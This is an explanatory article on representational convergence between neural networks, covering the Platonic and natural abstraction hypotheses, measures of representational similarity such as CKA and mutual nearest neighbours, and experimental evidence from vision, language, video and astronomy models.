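# Representational convergence between neural networks as evidence for shared abstractions

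## Representations, abstractions and the two hypotheses

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways as the networks grow larger or more capable. Researchers began comparing networks in this way in the mid-2010s, first among image-recognition systems and later between systems that handle different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks converge because they are all coming to model the same world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) had already made the broader proposal that minds of all kinds, including human ones, will tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. Convergence among networks looks like evidence for this broader hypothesis, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the networks share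 and why.

### What a network does with an apple

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each artificial neuron in a layer produces one number, and the layer passes the list of these numbers to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input, such as a photograph of an apple, is that layer's representation of the input. In a modern model, the list contains thousands of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) compares studying a single layer to taking a snapshot of activity in one region of a brain.

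A list of numbers, or vector, also marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, called the embedding space. Photographs of apples and oranges usually lie near one another in this space, and photographs of cars lie further away. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve its score on a task, and that score is called the training objective. A language model's objective is typically to predict the next word of a text. A vision model's might be to name the object in a picture, fill in hidden patches, or recognise two crops as parts of one photograph. Designers don't specify the arrangement of points, either directly or through these objectives. It emerges during training because it helps with the task.

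Suppose now that two networks have only two neurons in the layer of interest, and that they give three items these (invented) representations:

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| orange | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| car | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |

The two networks give the items different coordinates, but the relations between the items are the same. The apple of network B lies right beside the car of network A, so matching items by their raw coordinates would pair apples with cars. One way to score how alike two items are is the inner product, which is found by multiplying their first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together, and adding the results. In both networks, this gives 14 for apple and orange, 3 for orange and car, and −1 for apple and car. The scores match because network B's points are network A's points rotated by 90 degrees,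 which leaves their shape unchanged.

Real networks differ in this arbitrary way because training starts from random connection strengths and the objective depends only on the final output. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the outputs unchanged, so nothing in training determines which neuron does which job. Rotating the whole layer also leaves the outputs unchanged if the next step is a weighted sum that can undo the rotation. Two networks may also have layers of different sizes, so that their coordinates cannot be matched one to one. For these reasons, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes a common representation as sameness "up to some transform", which might be a shift, a change of scale or a rotation.

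Researchers therefore compare the relations between vectors. Huh and colleagues define three terms for this. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector to every input (the word also refers to the vector itself). A kernel is the table of inner products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs, K(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩. A similarity metric takes the kernels of two networks and returns a single number for how well they agree. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described the result to Quanta Magazine as "the similarity of similarities". Much of the literature calls this quantity "representational alignment", but "representational similarity" avoids confusion with the unrelated problem of aligning AI systems with human intentions.

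The method also works across modalities (kinds of data such as images, text and audio). It needs only paired items, such as a photograph of an apple for the vision model and the word "apple" or a caption for the language model, so neither model has to process the other's input.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks with different objectives, training data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation ...". They picture a single world, Z, that produces different kinds of data. A camera turns some piece of Z into an image, X, and a person describes the same piece in a text, Y. The vision model receives only the Xs and the language model only the Ys, but both kinds of data come from Z, so two models that become good enough at capturing what produced their data should end up with kernels that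 agree. In their example, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in a language model should roughly equal the similarity between pictures of the two fruits in a vision model.

The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from its shadows on a wall. The shadows stand for training data. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models match "because they're both shadows of the same world".

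The phrase "statistical model of reality" means only a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, that is, which things happen, how often, and together with what. Huh and colleagues allow a reading on which an "event" is just a label that ties observations together, with no further physical meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a grand version of the hypothesis, on which models approach a single underlying reality, from a modest one, on which they may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

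The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that this common representation reflects the reality behind the data. The first claim could be true without the second if, for instance, every strong network had picked up the same quirk of the photographs that people post online.

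The hypothesis is also about a trend. Huh and colleagues expect larger models, more data and a greater variety of tasks to make representations more similar. A high similarity score between two current networks doesn't establish convergence, which requires the score to rise as networks improve.

The claim applies only to systems that must do well at many tasks. Huh and colleagues grant that a predictor of protein structures and a program for keeping a car in its lane may share very little. The channels must also carry much the same information. The word "apple" does not specify whether the fruit is red or green, touch conveys shape but not colour, and a photograph can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that when channels share only some of their information, the amount they share limits how similar the representations can become.

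### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction here is a summary that discards most of the information about something and keeps what is useful for some range of predictions. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a computer, which at the lowest level is a vast number of moving electrons. An engineer can ignore nearly all of this detail and track only the voltages at various points on the chips, then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chips as idealised logic circuits, and still predict what the computer will do. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that an atomically precise description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough for prediction.

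Wentworth conjectured that the world itself largely fixes which summaries are worth having. He split the conjecture into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
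- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

(The third label is a little unfortunate for present purposes. Wentworth means agreement among different kinds of mind, with no implication that the agreement grows with scale.)

"Far away" can mean distant in space or later in time. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so the details of the starting state soon become useless for prediction. The only information that survives is what the dynamics conserve, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he stresses that this is a property of the gas, so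 a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be left with the same few numbers.

That covers the first sub-claim better than the third, since minds have different goals and might therefore need different summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner respond with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair on the cat moves, because noise swamps such small effects before they reach the mouse. Almost any other creature nearby would need the same information, whatever its goals. If most minds have to predict similar things, and few summaries are good for predicting them, then most minds should end up with similar summaries.

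In Chan, Lang and Jenner's restatement, the abstractions that different systems learn can be similar without being identical, because most cognitive systems learn subsets of one shared set. One system may track a gear's angle and speed and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that the shared set must be roughly discrete. If any weighted combination of speed and temperature were as good a concept as speed alone, there would be a continuous range of concepts to choose from, and two minds could have similar concepts without ever having exactly the same one.

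Wentworth thought abstractability and human-compatibility were empirical questions, but he hoped to settle much of the third sub-claim by proving theorems. In 2021 he wrote that even the tools needed for a test did not exist yet. The mathematics has advanced since then, mainly through the natural latent. This is a variable that can be worked out from any single part of a system, and the parts are independent once its value is known.

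### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People's wants involve things like trees, cars and other people, which do not appear in a description of the world in terms of particles. Someone who asks an AI system to protect a forest therefore relies on the system having a concept of a forest that roughly matches a person's. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a capable system will have that concept anyway, and the remaining task is to point to it. If the hypothesis is false, the system's closest concept could fit every example that anyone checked and still differ from the human one in an unfamiliar case.

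Inspection raises the same issue, because a researcher who searches a network for its concept of deception can succeed only if the network contains something that a human would recognise under that name. Wentworth's own plan depends on this, since he wants to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the system's search for plans towards it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes the purpose of the field in much the same terms. Shared concepts would not by themselves make a system safe, because two agents can share a concept and still have conflicting aims.

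### From similar networks to natural abstractions

The Platonic representation hypothesis is about the overall geometry of neural networks' vectors and does not involve human concepts or low-dimensional summaries. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the particular concepts that minds in general use, and it includes no prediction about scale.

Researchers still connect the two hypotheses. The Shallow Review entry lists Huh and colleagues' 2024 paper among the outputs of natural-abstractions research. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) go further and use the paper as evidence for convergence. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that humans divide the world into similar categories before they hear the words, and that neural networks appear to contain many concepts humans can interpret. They also cite Huh and colleagues, along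 with the success of grafting and merging networks, as a sign that modern networks largely share their internal representations. They conclude that a high degree of convergence is the default among humans, among AI systems, and between the two.

Written out in full, the argument from networks to natural abstractions needs five premises:

1. Separately trained neural networks represent the same inputs in similar ways.
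2. The similarity grows as the networks become larger or more capable.
3. Shared training data, shared objectives and shared architectures do not explain the similarity; the structure of the world does.
4. What the networks share is abstractions, that is, low-dimensional summaries of the world.
5. These abstractions are the ones that humans use.

If all five hold, then quite different learners have learned the same human concepts because the world makes those concepts worth learning. This is very nearly what Wentworth proposed.

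Measurements can provide direct evidence about the first two premises, and Huh and colleagues' test on captioned pictures from Wikipedia bears on both. Supporting the claim that the world explains the similarity requires comparisons that rule out other explanations. Quanta Magazine roughly ranks such comparisons by the strength of their evidence. Strong models trained on the same data may resemble one another only because they have become better at grasping that dataset's quirks. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence, and similarity between models trained on different kinds of data is stronger still.

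Similar representations do not by themselves show that networks share abstractions. A kernel can show that a network represents apples as closer to oranges than to cars, but not whether the network has a variable for fruit, or whether that variable holds the information that is relevant far away. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also distinguishes the idea that the world supports low-dimensional summaries from the idea that many learners converge on them. Work on natural abstractions tends to combine the two. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both had to move fast through water, but that shape also depended on having a backbone. Octopuses hunt in the same sea but have no backbone and a different shape. Learners might likewise develop common abstractions under common pressures, and those abstractions might depend as much on how the learners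 are built as on the world they learn from.

The last premise concerns people. Two networks could sort photographs in very similar ways that no person would recognise, and the similarity would then be of little use to anyone hoping to instruct them in human terms.

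## How the similarity of two representations is measured

The first two premises of the argument from networks to natural abstractions depend on a numerical measure of how similar two representations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures, and different measures can give different results for the same pair of networks.

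For all the measures below, a researcher first runs the same n items through both networks and records one layer of each. The first network's vectors form a table X, with one row per item and one column per neuron, and the second network's vectors form a table Y. A given row must belong to the same item in both tables, but the tables can have different numbers of columns. The researcher usually subtracts each column's average from that column, which removes any difference that comes from shifting all of a network's vectors by the same amount.

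### Differences that should not count

Two networks can have the same geometry and quite different tables, as with the rotated apple, orange and car, so a measure has to disregard some differences. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either table leaves the score unchanged. Three kinds of transformation matter most:

- Rotation turns the whole cloud of points and keeps all distances and angles. (The mathematical term, orthogonal transformation, also covers mirror images and reordering the neurons.)
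- Uniform scaling multiplies every number by the same positive factor, so all distances grow or shrink together.
- An invertible linear map can stretch some directions, squeeze others and slant the axes, provided that another linear map can undo it. Multiplying one neuron's output by 100 is an example. Distances change, and so can the list of an item's nearest neighbours.

Most similarity measures are invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. Whether a measure should also be invariant to every invertible linear map is more contentious. The argument for it is that a following layer that takes weighted sums could undo any such map, just as it can undo a rotation.

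Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give two arguments against this invariance. The first is that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are items, some weighted sum of its neurons can reproduce any pattern of values across the items, so a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every such representation, barring degenerate cases. This problem arises in practice because modern layers have thousands of neurons and tests often use only about a thousand items.

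Their second argument is that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's connections in small steps, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random connections end up with similar directions of greatest variation. A measure that ignores the amount of variation along each direction therefore discards something the networks have in common.

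### The main measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns that weighted sums of neurons can produce in both networks. It chooses weights w for the first network and v for the second so that the two resulting lists of n numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then finds further pairs of weights, each giving patterns uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has p correlations, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The usual score is their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p. CCA detects whether two layers contain the same linearly readable information but ignores how prominent that information is, so a pattern that accounts for half of all the variation counts no more than one barely above the noise.

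Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is meant to limit the influence of noise by applying CCA only to the directions of greatest variation, usually enough to account for 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original representation.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' kernels (their tables of inner products), K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The linear version multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the two tables:

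CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance along both. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine most of the score, while differences along low-variance ones hardly affect it.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher computes the distance between every two items in each network, which gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 numbers, and correlates the lists:

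RSA = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

RSA usually uses Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the two networks agree in ranking all the pairs from most to least alike, regardless of how much the distances differ.

Procrustes distance comes from laying one cloud of points over the other. It uses the rotation Q that brings them closest together and measures the gap that remains:

d = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

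Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect match gives 0, and larger numbers mean less similarity. The measure depends on the points' actual positions as well as their order, because the gap includes every point's displacement.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses distances only to find neighbours. For each item i, let A(i) be the set of k items nearest to it in the first network and B(i) the corresponding set in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the sets have in common:

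mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap does not depend on the order of the neighbours within each list or on anything beyond the k-th neighbour, so distant clusters can move a long way without changing the score.

The measures have these invariances:

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
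| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| RSA, with straight-line distances and ranks | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | unchanged if both tables are first given the same overall size | can change |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

RSA's row depends on which distance is used. Some researchers use one minus the correlation between two items' vectors, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that a rotation can then change the score.

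### A neighbour score worked by hand

Suppose a vision model and a language model each process five items, and k = 2. The lists below are invented.

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | orange, basketball | orange, car | 1/2 |
| orange | apple, basketball | apple, car | 1/2 |
| basketball | apple, orange | bicycle, car | 0 |
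| bicycle | car, basketball | car, basketball | 1 |
| car | bicycle, basketball | bicycle, basketball | 1 |

The vision model places the basketball among round fruit, and the language model places it among manufactured things. The score is (½ + ½ + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

This overlap is only slightly more than we would expect from two unrelated models. For the apple, each model's list contains two of the four other items. If the lists were unrelated, each of the vision model's two neighbours would have a 2-in-4 chance of appearing on the language model's list, so the expected overlap would be 0.5. Even a perfect overlap for one item means little here, because two unrelated lists would be identical one time in six.

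The same reasoning works for any k and n. Each of the k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of appearing on an unrelated list, so the expected number of shared neighbours is k²/(n − 1). Dividing by k gives a chance level of k/(n − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this result for independent representations.

Real tests use a much larger gallery, which is the set of items searched for a model's neighbours. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, which is roughly one shared neighbour for every ten items. A score of 0.1 would be about ten times the chance level. With the same k and a gallery of only 100 items, the chance level would be about 0.1, so the same score would be no evidence of similarity.

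Small changes to the formula also affect the score. Jaccard similarity, a common variant, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items on the two lists combined. This lowers the apple's overlap from 1/2 to 1/3 and the score for all five items from 0.6 to 0.53.

### The same neighbours at different distances

Now suppose that two networks have just one neuron each in the layer of interest, so that every item is a point on a line:

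| Item | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 10 |
| orange | 1 | 11 |
| dog | 10 | 0 |
| cat | 11 | 1 |
| car | 20 | 20 |
| bus | 21 | 21 |

In both networks, apple and orange are nearest neighbours, as are dog and cat, and car and bus. The neighbour score with k = 1 is therefore 1, the maximum, against a chance level of 0.2. But network C places the animals between the fruit and the vehicles, while network D places the fruit between the animals and the vehicles, so measures that use all the distances find much less similarity. RSA, with straight-line distances and ranks, is about 0.32. For single neurons, linear CKA is the square of the correlation between the two columns, which is about 0.25 here. After the tables are scaled to the same overall size, the squared Procrustes distance is about 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

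With k = 2, each item also has a neighbour from outside its pair, and this neighbour differs between the networks for every item. The neighbour score falls to 0.5, barely above the new chance level of 0.4. A smaller k therefore makes the comparison more local.

Whether networks C and D are similar depends on what one wants to know. Huh and colleagues used a neighbour score for their main results because they thought CKA was too strict for their purpose. CKA takes account of exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter much. This is a reasonable argument, but they also report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. A rising neighbour score is therefore evidence that models increasingly place the same things close together, but it does not show whether their overall arrangements also become more alike.

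### Comparing images with captions

To compare vision and language models, Huh and colleagues use 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Image 7 fills row 7 of one table, and caption 7 fills row 7 of the other. They look for each image's nearest neighbours among the other images, and each caption's among the other captions. If images 12 and 300 are among the nearest neighbours of image 7, the score depends on whether captions 12 and 300 are among those of caption 7.

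The researcher first has to reduce each input to one vector. A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and Huh and colleagues average these over each caption. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong signal. For vision models, they use the class token, an extra position whose vector summarizes the image. They also truncate unusually large entries, which could otherwise dominate the distances, and scale every vector to the same length.

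Researchers then have to choose which layers to compare, and nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues score every pair of layers and report the highest result. For a 12-layer model and a 32-layer model, that is the highest of 384 scores. The highest of many scores tends to be high even for unrelated networks, which gives deeper models an advantage unless the researcher corrects for it.

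### When measures disagree about the same networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image-recognition network, each trained from a different random start. Because the copies had the same design, the researchers expected each layer in one copy to be most similar to the same layer in another. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% or 15.1% for SVCCA and 1.4% or 10.6% for CCA, depending on how the correlations are averaged. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well.

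This result seems to favour CKA, but a measure can pass such a test and still miss important differences. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, therefore ran two tests on BERT, a 12-layer language model. In the first, they compared copies trained from different random starts. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better, distinguishing the seventh layer of another copy from the fourth or tenth layer of the same one. Procrustes distance did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

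The second test damaged a representation on purpose. Ding and colleagues deleted its principal components (its main directions of variation) one after another, starting with the smallest. Meanwhile they tracked how well a simple classifier could use what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each measure, they counted the damage as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between copies trained from different random starts. The results for the last layer were:

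| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The ranking is the reverse of the one in the first test. CKA depends so heavily on the largest directions that removing the others barely changes the score, even when they contain information that the classifier needs. Two representations can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ in ways that matter for a task.

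Ding and colleagues also tested whether networks that are further apart on a given measure differ more in performance. Across the language tests, the average rank correlation between distance and difference in performance was 0.58 for Procrustes distance, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, though the measure with the highest correlation varied from test to test. On sentences designed to test numerical reasoning, which were unlike the training data, no measure's correlation exceeded about 0.12.

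*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, generalises this approach. It either checks a measure's scores against differences in the networks' predictions, or builds groups of networks whose members should resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The first check is hard to extend to a vision model and a language model, since they usually make no predictions in common. It is also limited within a single modality because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, two networks can give similar outputs while using dissimilar representations.

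### Why no score is high in itself

Whether a score of 0.3 is high depends first on what unrelated networks would score. For the neighbour score, this baseline depends on k and the size of the gallery, and for CKA it rises with the width of the layers relative to the number of items, as Gröger and colleagues show. They calibrate each score by comparing it with the scores the same networks get when the pairing of items is shuffled.

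The top of the scale is just as uncertain across modalities. A neighbour score of 1 would require every caption to have the same neighbours as its image. Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so even ideal models would probably score below 1, and nobody knows by how much. Gröger and colleagues accept that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, even after calibration. Kornblith and colleagues call the measurement problem ill-defined, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture.

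Within a modality, researchers can compare a similarity score with the scores between copies of one network trained from different random starts, as Ding and colleagues did in their deletion test. There is no equivalent baseline for comparing a vision model with a language model, so researchers rely mostly on relative scores. They fix the items, the measure and the value of k, score many pairs of models, and check whether the more capable pairs score higher.

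## The evidence for convergence with scale, within and between modalities

Comparisons of this kind can support three claims that writers often merge: that networks are more similar than expected by chance, that they become more similar as they get larger or more capable, and that they are all converging on one endpoint. So far, researchers have found similarity almost everywhere they have looked. They have found that it increases with size or capability in many settings but not all, and they have very little evidence about whether there is a single endpoint.

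### Generalising and memorising networks

An early test used networks of identical design. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One group learned from the correct labels. Another learned from randomly shuffled labels, with the same shuffle for all five networks, so a frog might be labelled a truck. Nothing in the pictures predicts such labels, so these networks could succeed only by memorising every example.

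The early layers were about equally similar among the networks trained on correct labels and among the memorising networks. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and a generalising one. Morcos and colleagues attribute this to generalising being the more constrained task, since there are many ways to memorise a list and fewer ways to pick up regularities that also hold for new pictures.

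"Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation" compared networks with 0.25 to 7 times the usual number of filters per layer. Wider networks were more similar to each other, as measured by PWCCA, a distance measure the paper introduced. The correlation between two networks' distance and their accuracy on new images was −0.96, so the more similar networks were also more accurate. But because width and accuracy rose together, the experiment can't show which of them accounts for the similarity. Most later work on convergence has the same problem.

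Bansal and colleagues contrast the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which even networks that differ only in their random starting point can develop incompatible internal representations. If the Anna Karenina scenario holds, more data, a larger network or longer training should produce a better version of the same representation, a prediction they call "more is better". For example, if one vision model has poor curve detectors, a stronger model should have good curve detectors rather than a quite different mechanism.

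### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues looked for this pattern among 78 existing vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant and trained with several objectives. Sixty were ResNets, an older type of image network, trained to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. The last was an untrained ResNet with random connection strengths.

They rated the models' competence on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). For each task, they fitted a linear classifier to a model's vectors and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by competence and computed the average neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs from a separate dataset of places (Places-365) and k = 10.

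Huh and colleagues found that the models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. On a two-dimensional map of all 78 models, the competent ones were close together and the weak ones were scattered.

This is good evidence that similarity and competence go together, but it does not come from a controlled experiment. Of the 60 ResNets, 56 were trained on various realistic and synthetic image datasets other than the standard ones. A network trained on synthetic images is likely to classify photographs poorly and also to represent them in an unusual way. The variety of training data may therefore explain some of the differences among the weak models' representations.

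### Language models against vision models

Their other main experiment compared vision models with language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). Huh and colleagues rated each language model by how well it predicts ordinary web text, using one minus the average number of bits it needs to encode a byte of text, so higher is better.

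The language models' similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this rating. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. Most of these vision models had never processed text, and the language models had never processed images, so in most pairs neither model's arrangement could have come from the other.

CLIP is an exception because it is trained to match images with their captions. CLIP models scored higher than the other vision models, as expected, so their scores are poor evidence that vision and language converge independently. Fine-tuning CLIP to classify ImageNet images reduced its similarity to language models, which shows that extra training can make a vision model less similar to language models if the new objective is narrower.

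Huh and colleagues then asked whether the language models most similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, were also better at language tasks. They added newer model families such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, performance rose linearly with similarity. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, performance rose more abruptly, which the researchers liken to the emergence of a new ability. They had expected similarity and performance to be linked if models were approaching a more accurate picture of reality. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that stronger language models tend to be better at most things, so anything that rises with general capability will correlate with arithmetic performance.

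The highest cross-modal score in the main experiment was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues say openly that they don't know whether this reflects strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with major differences left to explain. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level for this gallery. It also means that, of the ten nearest neighbours of a typical image, more than eight are missing from its caption's list. (Later re-analyses with calibrated scores and larger galleries have cast doubt on parts of the trend itself.)

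To test whether sparse captions lower the score, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions to several lengths. The average score rose with caption length, as their view predicts.

### Video and richer descriptions

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, took this idea much further by using video. They tested 121 vision and language models on 1,024 clips from VATEX, a dataset of YouTube videos lasting about ten seconds each. Ten people had each written a separate caption for every clip. The researchers could therefore vary how much each side received, averaging a vision model's vectors over more frames and joining more captions into one text. They kept the same neighbour score with k = 10, so the results are roughly comparable with 0.16:

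| Visual input | Text input | Models | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | One caption | DINOv2 and the best language model outside the Gemma family | 0.18 |
| One frame | One caption | Best image model and a Gemma 2 language model | about 0.21 |
| Several frames, averaged | One caption | Best image model | about 0.22 |
| Many frames | Several captions | Best combinations | close to 0.4 |

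VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text to fill in hidden parts of videos, had the highest score with a single caption. Using ten captions instead of one raised scores by 60% on average. On a second dataset, splitting one long caption into ten short ones also raised scores, so part of the benefit comes from the form of the text rather than from new information.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a formula to these gains:

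score = S − C₁ × (frames)^−α − C₂ × (captions)^−β

S is the score that a pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions, and the other two terms are the penalties for having only a few of each. For VideoMAEv2 and a Gemma 2 language model, the fitted values are S = 0.41, C₁ = 0.15, α = 0.75, C₂ = 0.13 and β = 1.30. With 16 frames and one caption, the formula gives 0.41 − 0.02 − 0.13 = 0.26. With ten captions, the caption penalty is close to zero and the score is about 0.38. For DINOv2, S is 0.37.

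Captions with little detail therefore explain a good part of the low score that puzzled Huh and colleagues, but not all of it, because even with unlimited input these models would disagree about roughly six neighbours in ten. S is extrapolated from one dataset for one pair of models, so it isn't a general ceiling. The improvement also isn't convergence, because Zhu and colleagues changed only the inputs, not the models.

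The study also found that, among video models trained without text, those more similar to the language model tended to be better at recognising actions, estimating depth, locating the camera and tracking objects. The correlation was only weak for tracking individual points.

Much of the agreement between video and language models seems to concern which things appear in a video, and less of it concerns when they appear. Zhu and colleagues used 180 synthetic clips in which one coloured circle appears before or after another. Language models tended to place a caption like "A red circle appears after a blue circle" nearest to the caption with the colours swapped, which uses the same words but reverses the order of events. The logically equivalent caption, which swaps the colours and uses "before" instead of "after", was no closer than one that contradicted the original. Video models ranked the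 neighbours differently. On real videos, replacing each caption with one that gave the events in the wrong order lowered the scores only modestly, though the drop was larger for the models most similar to text.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), all 143 pairs of video and text models still score significantly above chance on similarity after calibration. However, the scores rise less with model capacity when the measure requires closer agreement about distances.

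### Galaxies through different instruments

A caption contains only what its writer chose to mention. Astronomy offers paired data without captions, because several instruments have observed the same galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* (Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treated each instrument as a modality. It used images from two ground-based surveys, Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) and the DESI Legacy Survey, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), and spectra from the DESI instrument, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Most of the image models had been trained mainly on everyday photographs.

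The neighbour score between instruments rose in 28 of 33 steps from one size to the next within a model family. In comparisons of adjacent sizes on the same images, the larger pair of models was more similar than the smaller pair in 14 of 18 cases. Both results are statistically significant on a simple test that treats every step as independent, but this overstates their significance because the same few models appear in many of the steps.

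The comparison of JWST with HSC images used the same network for both, so a high score shows only that one network responds consistently to images from two telescopes. The comparison between spectra and images is stronger evidence of convergence because it involves two separately trained networks, one of which had processed only spectra. Its scores ranged from 0.28% to 0.55% among about 18,600 galaxies, compared with about 0.04% for shuffled pairs. The similarity is therefore real, but it grew only slightly with model size. DINOv2's score rose from 0.28% to 0.31% as the model became fifty times larger.

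In 2026, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues published an enlarged version of *The Platonic Universe* with eleven families of models, ranging from roughly ten million to ten billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). This time they also measured how well a linear predictor could read three physical properties from each model's vectors: redshift (which indicates distance), stellar mass and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. Models that did better on physics were more similar to the rest of the collection, with rank correlations of 0.46 on JWST images and 0.43 on HSC images. CKA showed no such trend.

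The link between physics performance and the neighbour score also held between spectra and images, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the number of parameters. In 21 pairs of models, they also deleted the directions that the physics predictors used. Similarity fell in every pair, but it did not fall when they deleted random directions. This is unusually direct evidence that part of what the networks share is information about galaxies themselves.

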